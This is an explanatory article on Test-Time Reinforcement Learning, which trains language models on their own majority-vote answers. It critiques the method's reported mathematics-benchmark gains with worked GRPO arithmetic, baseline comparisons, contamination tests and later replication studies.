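# Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL): training language models on their own majority vote

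## How TTRL trains on questions without answers

Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) trains a language model on questions that come without answers. The model attempts each question many times, a program finds the most common final answer, and training makes attempts ending in that answer more likely. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab introduced the method in *TTRL* in April 2025, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper that September. Most of the experiments use competition mathematics, where a program can easily compare final answers.

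A language model picks each word partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how much), so repeated attempts at a hard question usually produce different reasoning and often different answers. Self-consistency, a technique from 2022, samples several responses and takes the most frequent final answer. Researchers therefore track both pass@1, the share of single responses that are correct, and maj@n, the share of questions on which the most frequent of n answers is correct. The gap can be large. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that voting raised a 540-billion-parameter Google model's score from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

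Huang and colleagues then drew 32 responses per question from the model, kept those that reached the most frequent answer, right or wrong, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce them. Its majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, though the training used no reference answers.

TTRL combines majority voting with test-time training and reinforcement learning from checkable answers. Test-time training adjusts a model's parameters on the inputs it has to answer, using an objective that needs no labels. In reinforcement learning from checkable answers, a program scores each response 1 if its final answer matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training makes responses that scored 1 more likely. TTRL applies this procedure to the test questions, using the majority answer in place of the known correct one.

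### The training loop

For each question, the model generates 64 responses. A program extracts the final answer from each and counts them. The most frequent answer, here called the majority answer, has to beat every other answer but need not reach half of the votes. It becomes the pseudo-label, a stand-in for the true answer, and each response receives the reward

R(ŷᵢ, y) = 1 if ŷᵢ = y, and 0 otherwise,

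where ŷᵢ is the answer in response i and y is the pseudo-label. Ground-truth training, the same reinforcement learning with real answers, uses this formula with y set to the correct answer. The switch therefore takes little programming. PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), the authors' code repository, presents it as a change to the reward function.

All 64 responses vote, but only 32 of them enter the update, which saves computation. The update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from the DeepSeekMath project, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts. GRPO scores each response against the others for the same question:

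Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The effect is proportional to the size of the advantage, up to a limit on each update. If every response agrees, all the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing in that round.

The updated model then moves on to other questions. When a question comes up again, the model generates new answers and a new vote sets the pseudo-label, which may differ from the old one. Zuo and colleagues regard this as the main difference from earlier self-training, which fixed its labels in advance. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) described essentially the same loop a month later, calling it Self-Rewarded Training.

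Small test sets need many passes. Zuo and colleagues used 10 passes for MATH-500 (500 problems), 30 for AMC (83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions) and 80 for AIME 2024 (30 harder problems from the invitational exam that follows the AMC). Over a full AIME run, the model makes 5,120 attempts at each question. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each benchmark, using eight A100 graphics processors and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

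### A right majority and a wrong one

For example, the correct answer to a question is 12, and the model gives 8 responses: 4 end in 12, and the other 4 end in four different numbers. The pseudo-label is 12, so the rewards are four 1s and four 0s, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The correct responses get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. An answer key would have produced the same rewards and advantages, so TTRL is equivalent to ground-truth training on this question.

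On a harder question, three of 16 responses might share a wrong answer, two might be correct, and the other 11 might each give a different wrong answer. The shared wrong answer wins the vote, so the mean reward is 3/16, or 0.1875, and the standard deviation is √(0.1875 × 0.8125), or about 0.39.

| Responses | Number | Reward from the vote | Reward from an answer key | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from an answer key |
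|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wrong answer | 3 | 1 | 0 | +2.08 | −0.38 |
| Correct answer | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.48 | +2.65 |
| Scattered wrong answers | 11 | 0 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.38 |

(The figures use the form of the standard deviation that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out, which divides by the number of responses. Dividing by one fewer gives +2.02 and −0.47.)

When the most common answer is wrong, the update pushes the model towards it and away from the correct answer. A correct response gets the same reward as a stray mistake. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) objects to majority voting on these grounds. In its example, a common answer has 7 votes and the correct one has 4, and those 4 responses get no reward, so any information they held is lost.

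The advantage of +2.08 is also twice what the correct responses received on the easier question, although the majority behind it is much weaker. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a share f of the responses agrees with the pseudo-label, each of them gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), which grows as f shrinks. That makes sense when the label comes from an answer key, because a rare correct response should be strongly reinforced, but when the label comes from a vote, a small f means that the model has no clear answer. GRPO thus gives its largest advantages to the least reliable labels. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 64 responses per question and found that very frequent answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between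 could be either.

Fine-tuning on voted answers is partly protected from wrong majorities. Huang and colleagues noticed that these tend to have few votes and so add few bad examples to the training set. The question with 3 votes out of 16 would carry 38% of the weight of the question with 4 out of 8. GRPO removes most of this protection. Its total upward push on a question is proportional to √(f(1 − f)), where f is the majority's share of the votes. This is 0.39 for the first question and 0.50 for the second, so the first gets 78% as much push as the second.

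Yu and colleagues replaced the normalised advantages with fixed ones on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. TTRL's score rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500. They call the comparison preliminary, and the AIME gain is about one and a half questions out of 30, but the arithmetic does predict an improvement.

### The "Lucky Hit" argument

It is surprising that TTRL works on hard benchmarks, where the majority answer is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct on only 37% of the questions, a figure Zuo and colleagues call label accuracy. They explain TTRL's success by its reward accuracy, which was 92%. Reward accuracy is the share of responses that receive the same reward the true answer would have given them.

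They call the reason for the gap a "Lucky Hit". When the pseudo-label is wrong, a response with a different wrong answer still fails to match it and correctly gets a reward of 0. The 11 scattered errors in the table are lucky hits. Lucky hits are more common when a model's mistakes are more scattered. The model's mistakes on AIME were widely scattered, and its most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6% of its responses. Zuo and colleagues add that a weaker model can have more accurate rewards because it makes more mistakes.

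The description is correct but explains little. In the table, 11 of the 16 rewards match the answer key, a reward accuracy of 69%, and the update still goes the wrong way. A rule that gave every response 0 would match on 14 of 16, or 88%, but the model would learn nothing from it because equal rewards make every advantage zero. On AIME, where the model's pass@1 was 12.9%, an all-zero reward would have been about 87% accurate, compared with the 92% that Zuo and colleagues report. Their observation about weaker models also applies to the all-zero rule, which gets more accurate as the model gets worse.

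Later papers have repeated the argument. *TR-ICRL* (2026) applies it to a method that gives the model its rewards as messages, and reports 16.56% label accuracy and 71.71% reward accuracy on AIME 2024. If individual responses were correct no more often than the majority vote, giving every response a reward of 0 would have achieved at least 83% reward accuracy. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) gives a precise formula for reward accuracy but illustrates it with a correct minority response that receives 0, and calls that reward appropriate. Under the formula, that reward is an error, because an answer key would have given the response 1.

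A better measure treats correct and wrong responses separately. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO with faulty rewards and found that the direction of learning depends on the share of correct responses that get rewarded minus the share of wrong responses that get rewarded. Accuracy rises if this difference is positive and falls if it is negative. They confirmed the turning point at zero by adding artificial errors to the rewards in a programming task. For the 16-response question, the difference is 0/2 − 3/14, or −0.21. The sign is clear enough, but the figure is only a guide because they assume false rewards are spread evenly over wrong responses, whereas a vote puts them all on one answer.

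By this measure, TTRL does better on AIME than the critique so far might suggest. About 16.6% of responses earned a reward, about 12.9% were correct, and 8% received the wrong reward. These figures imply that roughly 83% of correct responses earned a reward, compared with only 7% of wrong ones. This is a rough estimate, because Zuo and colleagues measured pass@1 at a lower temperature than they used in training. On average, then, the rewards favored correct responses. That signal came from the 11 or so questions where the majority was right, which also had most of the correct responses. On the other 19, no correct response earned a reward. GRPO scales advantages separately for each question, so a strong signal on one question does not shrink the misdirected update on another.

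The rewards are more reliable on easier problems. *TRUER* (2026), which proposes a way to correct majority rewards, audited 92,160 responses to problems from the MATH dataset. Plain majority voting would have wrongly rewarded 4,012 of them and wrongly withheld a reward from 1,088, for a reward accuracy of 94.47%. That is close to the AIME figure, but about 63% of these responses were correct, so giving every response a reward of zero would have been only 37% accurate. The vote rewarded 98% of the correct responses and 12% of the wrong ones.

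Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a rival explanation of why wrong labels do limited damage in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update adds up contributions from many questions, all acting on the same parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. The errors from wrong labels pointed in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled, while the contributions of true rewards shared a direction and added up. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority, but they estimated that the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Flipping 30% of the true rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same number by a shared rule that favoured short wrong responses over long correct ones destroyed it.

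This is stronger evidence than reward accuracy because it compares the updates themselves, but it applies better to MATH-500 than to AIME. In their measurements, the common direction began to dominate between 37 and 50 questions, and AIME 2024 has 30. They also expect the cancellation to fail when training returns to the same questions often enough for the errors to build up, and TTRL returns to each AIME question 80 times.

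### When more votes help

Whether sampling more responses corrects a wrong label depends on why the label is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a wrong favourite from sampling error. A favourite is the answer the model would give most often over unlimited attempts. Sampling error occurs when some other answer happens to get the most votes in a limited number of responses.

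For a question with two possible answers, they show that the probability of sampling error is at most

exp(−2m(p − ½)²),

where m is the number of responses and p is the chance that any one of them is correct. Take m = 64 and p = 0.7. The exponent is −2 × 64 × 0.04 = −5.12, and the bound is 0.006. The favourite is correct, so the pseudo-label is wrong at most 0.6% of the time.

With p = 0.3 and 64 responses, the bound is again 0.006, because p is just as far from one half. But the wrong answer is now the more likely one, so the correct answer wins the vote only through sampling error, and the pseudo-label is wrong at least 99.4% of the time. With only 16 responses, the bound is 28% for either value of p, which leaves the correct answer more room to win by chance.

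Condorcet's jury theorem describes the favourable case. If each independent voter is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves this for classifiers. TTRL cannot be used to check whether a question falls into this case, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 60 times out of 64 produces the same vote count as one that gives the right answer 60 times. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong majority answer generally cannot be detected without outside information.

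They also compared 16, 32 and 64 responses in training runs on AMC. More responses gave steadier pseudo-labels and test accuracy, as the bound predicts. Their training method uses an algorithm other than GRPO, but the bound concerns only the vote, so it also applies to TTRL.

The restriction to two answers matters more, because a mathematics problem can have any number of possible answers. The correct answer can therefore win with less than half of the votes. *CITE* (2026) observes that the most common answer can be well ahead of each other answer and still have fewer votes than all the rare answers combined. The outcome depends on the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number of votes needed to identify the most likely answer grows as one over the square of that gap.

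Suppose the shares in the 16-response question were the model's true probabilities, 3/16 for the shared error and 2/16 for the correct answer. The gap is 1/16, and one over its square is 256, four times the 64 responses TTRL samples. In a vote of that size, the correct answer would finish ahead of the shared error about one time in six. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two answers start this close, sampling noise in the first few votes can decide which one the model settles on.

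## The reported gains and whether they were measured fairly

In the best-known TTRL result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, a relative increase of 211%. Zuo and colleagues also applied TTRL to models from several other developers. Each pair of numbers below is pass@1 before and after TTRL, in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
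| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 → 13.3 | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

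GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Gains on it are small, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse, though its scores before and after TTRL are both close to the 25% expected from guessing.

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so the best-known gain amounts to about eight more questions answered correctly. Mistral-Nemo's fall from 0.8% to 0 is a loss of four correct responses out of 480. Percentage increases also depend heavily on the starting score. Zuo and colleagues write that all six models in their main comparison improved by at least 105% on AIME 2024, but their figures for Qwen3-8B (26.9% to 46.7%) give an increase of 74%.

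The gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also reported as 159%, from 16.7% to 43.3%. The 211% figure is based on the average score over 16 sampled responses per question. The 159% figure uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word and so gives one answer per question. By this measure, the model went from 5 correct answers to 13. Zuo and colleagues took the 16.7% baseline from another paper. The choice of measure can matter a great deal on such a small test. The 1.5-billion-parameter version doubled its sampled score, from 7.7% to 15.8%, while its greedy score stayed at 20.0%.

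Two further results support the paper's claims. After training on one benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on the others, which the paper presents as evidence against overfitting. On MATH-500, the model's accuracy curve under TTRL came close to the curve for ground-truth training on the same 500 questions. The paper shows both results only as graphs, without stating the numbers, and both come from the model to which the objections below apply most strongly.

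### Weak baselines

A gain looks larger if the starting score is reported too low. In a 2025 post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models against Qwen's official figures and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, a standardised re-evaluation. Most of the papers had significantly underreported the starting scores, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested.

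The papers identified in their summary study random rewards, training on a single example and rewards based on a model's confidence. TTRL is not among them, and *A Sober Look* first appeared about two weeks before the TTRL paper, so neither the summary nor *A Sober Look* is direct evidence about TTRL. Other measurements do let us check TTRL's baselines.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without its chat template, the fixed text that marks a prompt as part of a conversation. The base model had never trained on conversations, and it performed much worse with the template.

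| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With template (Wu and colleagues) | 11.5 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
| Before TTRL (Zuo and colleagues) | 12.9 | 35.6 | 46.7 |
| Without template (Wu and colleagues) | 18.3 | 49.5 | 68.5 |
| After TTRL (Zuo and colleagues) | 40.2 | 68.1 | 83.4 |

TTRL's starting scores are close to the scores with the template. If the gain is measured from the scores without the template instead, it shrinks by about 59% on MATH-500, 43% on AMC and 20% on AIME 2024. These figures are rough because the two groups used different sampling settings and length limits. They suggest that dropping the template, without any training, would give more than half of the MATH-500 gain but only about a fifth of the AIME gain.

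Response lengths point to a related problem. Zuo and colleagues cut off responses from most models at 3,072 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, its responses to the easiest questions (level 1) averaged 2,339 tokens, and 25.9% were correct. Its responses to the hardest questions (level 5) averaged 1,751 tokens, and it did better on level 4 than on level 1. After training, its responses to the easiest questions averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were correct.

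It is strange for a model to write more about easy questions and get them wrong more often. Judging from these averages, many responses probably ran on until they hit the length limit and never gave a usable answer. If the responses that finished were already about 624 tokens long, about 70% of all responses must have hit the limit to bring the average to 2,339. This would mean that much of the improvement on easy questions came from the model learning to stop and state an answer.

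But weak baselines cannot explain all the gains. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 48.6% on MATH-500, higher than the 38% to 40% that Wu and colleagues measured for it, and still rose to 63.7%. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B had a limit of 32,768 tokens and scored 89.6% on MATH-500 before TTRL, so it could already finish and format its answers. It still gained 17.5 points on AIME 2024.

### Memorised test questions

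AIME 2024 took place in early 2024, and Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models that September. The questions and their solutions were online in time to enter the training data. The problems in MATH-500 come from MATH, a dataset published in 2021. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2025) points out that Alibaba's technical report for Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination from MATH.

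Wu and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving models only the beginning of each question. They checked whether the model could reproduce the rest word for word and whether it could still answer correctly. The table shows their results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without the chat template.

| Benchmark | Rest of question reproduced from first 60% | Correct answers, full question | Correct answers, first 40% only |
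|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 68.5 | 31.0 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 49.5 | 37.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 14.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |

The most damaging row is AIME 2024, where the model scored 14.2% without seeing most of the question, more than three-quarters of its score with the full text. Guessing cannot explain this, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The effect disappears on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. Given the first 60% of each question, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the rest for only 3.8% of the MATH-500 questions and none of the AMC or AIME questions.

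Memorisation would especially help TTRL. If a model recalls the right answer in some of its responses and makes scattered errors in the others, the recalled answer wins the vote, and training then makes the model give it more consistently. The score rises without the model getting better at mathematics. How much of the AIME gain arose this way is unknown. Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended with the equivalent of 12 correct answers, while the partial-question test shows clear recall of only about four to six questions. However, the model may remember more than this test shows.

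Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. They used 700 problems for training and 300 for testing at each of two difficulty levels. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers over right ones quickly ruined performance.

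This experiment is often relevant to claims about learning without labels, but it did not test TTRL. The closest condition rewarded agreement with the majority answer only where that answer was wrong. No condition used plain majority voting, which would have rewarded the right answer on many problems.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, raised a more basic doubt about results on Qwen models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward and measured how much its MATH-500 score changed from the initial 49.4%.

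| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Unlike TTRL, the majority-vote condition trained the model on a separate set of questions, with pseudo-labels from a single vote taken before training began. Even so, the table undermines one of TTRL's main supporting results, that it comes close to ground-truth training on MATH-500. That result is weak evidence that the vote supplies good labels if rewarding answers by coin toss achieves nearly three-quarters of the same gain.

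Random rewards can change a model because GRPO limits each update in proportion to a token's current probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. For a token at 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never restrains it. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally on average, but the limit favours what the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer produced a meaningful gain on average.

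One such tendency of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to write Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it cannot run the code. It did this in 65% of its responses before training and in more than 90% afterwards, and responses with code were roughly twice as likely to be right as those without. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its MATH-500 score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

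Weak baselines also explain part of these gains. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model scores 72.2% with greedy decoding and no chat template. After training, it scored 70.8% with random rewards, 73.5% with wrong majority answers, 76.5% with majority voting and 78.5% with ground-truth answers. Compared with the stronger baseline, majority voting still gained about 4 points and ground-truth training about 6, while random rewards and wrong majority answers made little difference.

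Researchers still disagree about why random rewards work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, lists the update limit, contamination and the general strength of the model as competing explanations and considers the question open. Chen and colleagues argue that such rewards can help even without contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasises the prompt. It found that random-reward training on strings of random tokens had sharply different effects depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, in both a Llama and a Qwen model. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say the gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

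The evidence from other models is more favourable to majority voting. On the AIME tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only when the reward was based on true answers or majority answers, so the vote must have carried information that the other rewards lacked.

### Other model families and a later exam

Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL itself on ten models, using Zuo and colleagues' code. It worked consistently on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on Llama or on OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. This conflicts with the gains that Zuo and colleagues report for Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models.

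The training settings may explain the conflict. Shao and colleagues did not tune them for each model because they lacked the computing power. Zuo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 for Qwen2.5-Math and the reasoning models and 0.6 for the rest, and they describe AIME runs that failed because of an unsuitable temperature or batch size. But if TTRL depends on such tuning, it is harder to use on questions without answers, where there is no accuracy score to tune against.

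*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports later results for plain TTRL, including on AIME 2025, as a baseline for the paper's own variant.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.7 → 13.3 | 0 → 0 | 20.6 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.1 → 20.0 | 6.4 → 15.6 | 43.6 → 52.4 | 77.2 → 81.0 |
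| Qwen3-4B | 3.3 → 36.7 | 1.8 → 33.3 | 19.3 → 71.4 | 52.9 → 89.1 |

Qwen3-4B's huge gains are the least convincing, because its starting scores look too low. Wu and colleagues measured the same model at 15.8% on AIME 2024, 11.7% on AIME 2025 and 42.7% on AMC. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, two months after AIME 2025, so its training data could have included that exam's questions. But the partial-question test found no sign of such contamination. Qwen3-4B could not reproduce the rest of any AIME 2025 question when given the first 60%.

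Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a cleaner test. Its starting scores are close to or above those Wu and colleagues reported, and it was released about five months before AIME 2025. It gained 9.2 points on that exam, or nearly three questions, compared with 1.9 points on AIME 2024. If TTRL mainly brought out memorised answers, the gain should have been larger on the older exam. This is the best evidence against contamination as a full explanation, but it comes from 30 questions with four responses each, and Lin and colleagues did not train the model with random rewards for comparison.

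For Llama, Lin and colleagues report a gain of 8.2 points on MATH-500, less than half of the 17.7 points that Zuo and colleagues report for the same model. On AIME 2025 the model scored 0 both before and after training, which is expected if the correct answer almost never appears among its responses. The scores after training on AIME 2024 and AMC (13.3% and 31.3%) exactly match those of Zuo and colleagues, so they may be copies of the original figures and should not count as independent confirmation.

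Lin and colleagues themselves argue that most of the gains come from questions the models could already solve some of the time, which bears on whether TTRL can teach a model anything new.

### Comparisons with models that never saw the questions

Zuo and colleagues compare TTRL with models trained on thousands or millions of labelled examples, though they concede that the different setup makes the comparison "seem unfair". With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with TTRL scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, 67.5% on AMC and 84.2% on MATH-500. Oat-Zero-7B, which started from the same model and trained on 8,900 labelled problems, scored 43.3%, 62.7% and 80.0%. They write that TTRL beat all of these models on AIME 2024, but their reported scores show that it tied with Oat-Zero-7B.

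The comparison also put some of the competing models at a severe disadvantage. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B normally writes long chains of reasoning, but the comparison limited its output to about 3,000 tokens, and it scored only 10.0% on AIME 2024. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 2.5% with that limit and 20.0% with 8,000 tokens.

The larger problem is that the scores measure different things. Oat-Zero-7B used one set of parameters for all three tests and was not trained on the test questions, so its scores estimate how well it would do on other questions of the same kind. Each TTRL score comes from a copy of the model that was trained on the questions in that test. This is legitimate if the goal is to answer a fixed list of questions, since the training uses no answer key, but the score does not show how well the model would do on new questions.

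It is fairer to compare TTRL with training on the same questions with the correct answers, or with the original model's majority vote. The natural test of whether the model has become better at mathematics is a benchmark it did not train on. Zuo and colleagues attempted this test, but only with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model's scores would rise on every mathematics benchmark if it just learned to finish its answers or to write more Python.

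## Can a model surpass its own majority vote?

The obvious alternative to TTRL is to sample 64 responses to each question from the starting model and take the most common answer. The accuracy of this method is called maj@64. Zuo and colleagues claim that after TTRL, the average accuracy of single responses is higher than the starting model's maj@64, and that maj@64 also rises. On MATH-500, Wilson and colleagues report, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a maj@64 of 66.4% before TTRL and 85.2% afterwards, a net gain of 94 questions out of 500.

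This is surprising because the vote is the only source of labels. If the majority answer to every question stayed the same, perfect training would make every response give that answer, so single-response accuracy would rise to the starting maj@64 and stop. But average single-response accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. The first 19.7 points of that gain reached the starting vote's accuracy, and the other 17.0 went beyond it.

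Zuo and colleagues say a model can surpass its starting majority vote because the voting is repeated during training. As the model improves, its votes become more accurate, which gives it better labels for the next round. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, average accuracy and majority-vote accuracy (both over 16 responses) rose together, and the final average was more than 20 points above the starting majority-vote accuracy. By contrast, they say older self-training cannot exceed the accuracy of the starting vote.

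Other results suggest that repeated voting is not essential. Huang and colleagues fixed their labels before training and still raised majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports that fixed labels worked about as well as updated ones. Wilson and colleagues did find an advantage for updated labels. After 20 training steps, labels from the current model supplied 98% of the update that true answers would have given, compared with 63% for labels from the starting model, although the two sets were almost equally accurate. But updating the labels does not explain how a wrong majority becomes right, because training on a question the majority gets wrong strengthens the wrong answer.

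The starting vote may also be too easy a target. Its 66.4% on MATH-500 is below the 68.5% that Wu and colleagues measured for single responses from the same model without its chat template. A vote without the template would probably have scored higher. On AIME 2024, the vote was right on 37% of questions at the start of training, and single responses averaged 40.2% at the end, a difference of about one question. Zuo and colleagues call the margin considerable on every benchmark, though their comparison may use different sampling settings from the training run.

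### The sharpening theorem

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, whose authors include Zuo, gives the main theoretical argument that TTRL only sharpens the model, meaning that it raises the probability of answers that were already likely. The argument treats one question at a time. Let p be the probability that a response ends in the majority answer. The training objective is the reward minus a penalty, with strength b, for moving away from the model as it was at the start of the round.

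The best possible model under this objective has a known form. It multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(reward/b) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their probability is multiplied by e^(1/b). All others have a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. Before rescaling, the total is p·e^(1/b) + (1 − p), so the new probability of the majority answer is

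p′ = p·e^(1/b) / (p·e^(1/b) + 1 − p).

If p = 0.40 and b = 1, the numerator is 0.40 × 2.718 = 1.087, the denominator is 1.687, and p′ is 0.64. A second round gives 0.83 and a third gives 0.93. The formula gives the same values whether or not the answer is correct.

The growth compounds because each round starts from the latest model. If the penalty always measured distance from the original model, the probability would stay at 0.64. Real training takes only a small step towards p′ in each round, but the theorem shows that p still approaches 1 if every update makes real progress and the majority answer never changes.

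As a check, the paper reports a separate training run on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 responses per step. At the start, the majority answer made up between 7% and 15% of the responses. After 50 steps, its share was at least 98.5% on all four problems, and the majority answer had never changed.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes on any question, which would keep maj@n fixed apart from sampling error. It therefore assumes the ceiling that Zuo and colleagues say they exceeded, so it cannot by itself refute an observed rise in maj@n. A rise of 94 questions would mean that the assumption failed on at least 94 questions.

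The paper defends the assumption by noting that an answer whose probability keeps growing will remain the most common. This argument works if only a question's own rewards affect its answers. Training on one problem at a time guarantees this, but TTRL trains the same parameters on many questions.

A larger experiment has the same limitation. Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on 25 MATH-500 problems, again separately. Its answer under greedy decoding changed between right and wrong on only 3 of them, with two becoming right and one becoming wrong. These runs used an entropy reward, which favours responses whose words the model was confident about, so they are only indirect evidence about voting.

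The same paper also has evidence that training on one question can correct another. One experiment trained a model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-rewarded response was usually wrong. Two problems outside this set still went from wrong to right. Another experiment used majority voting on 32 questions chosen because their majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. Since Qwen models can also gain from random rewards, the model may have improved by finishing its answers better rather than by getting better at mathematics. Either way, the improvement on those benchmarks did not depend on correct labels for the training questions.

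### Counting what happened to each question

Lin and colleagues tracked individual questions through TTRL, using three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500. They report that the models could solve 44.5% of the questions before training, learned to solve 0.7% and got worse on 21.6%. They conclude that TTRL mostly sharpens existing abilities and causes more damage than learning.

The categories in their appendix are less symmetrical than the names suggest. Each is defined by comparing the share of correct responses to a question over the first three checkpoints (saved stages of training) with the share over the last five.

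| Category | Correct at the start | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | at least 70% | at least 60% |
| Degraded | at least 50% | more than 20 points lower |
| Learned | below 15% | at least 50% |
| Marginal stable | 15% to 70% | higher, or at most 15 points lower |
| Always wrong | below 15% | below 50% |

(The table leaves out "marginal degraded", for smaller declines from a middling start.)

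A question whose accuracy falls from 95% to 70% can count as degraded, although its majority answer is still correct. A question whose accuracy rises from 20% to 100% counts as "marginal stable", which the appendix describes as no significant change. Average accuracy can therefore rise even when degraded questions far outnumber learned ones.

These categories also miss the most important event here, which is a model overturning its own wrong majority vote. This happens if 40% of responses give a wrong answer, 30% give the correct one, and training raises the correct answer to 100%. Lin and colleagues would not count this as learning, because the correct answer started above 15%. Their 0.7% figure shows that TTRL rarely solves questions the model almost always got wrong, but it doesn't measure how many wrong majorities TTRL corrected.

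The pooled share of degraded questions, 21.6%, depends heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On MATH-500, 53.8% of questions degraded for that model, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama on MATH-500 accounts for about 269 of the roughly 343 degraded questions in the pool.

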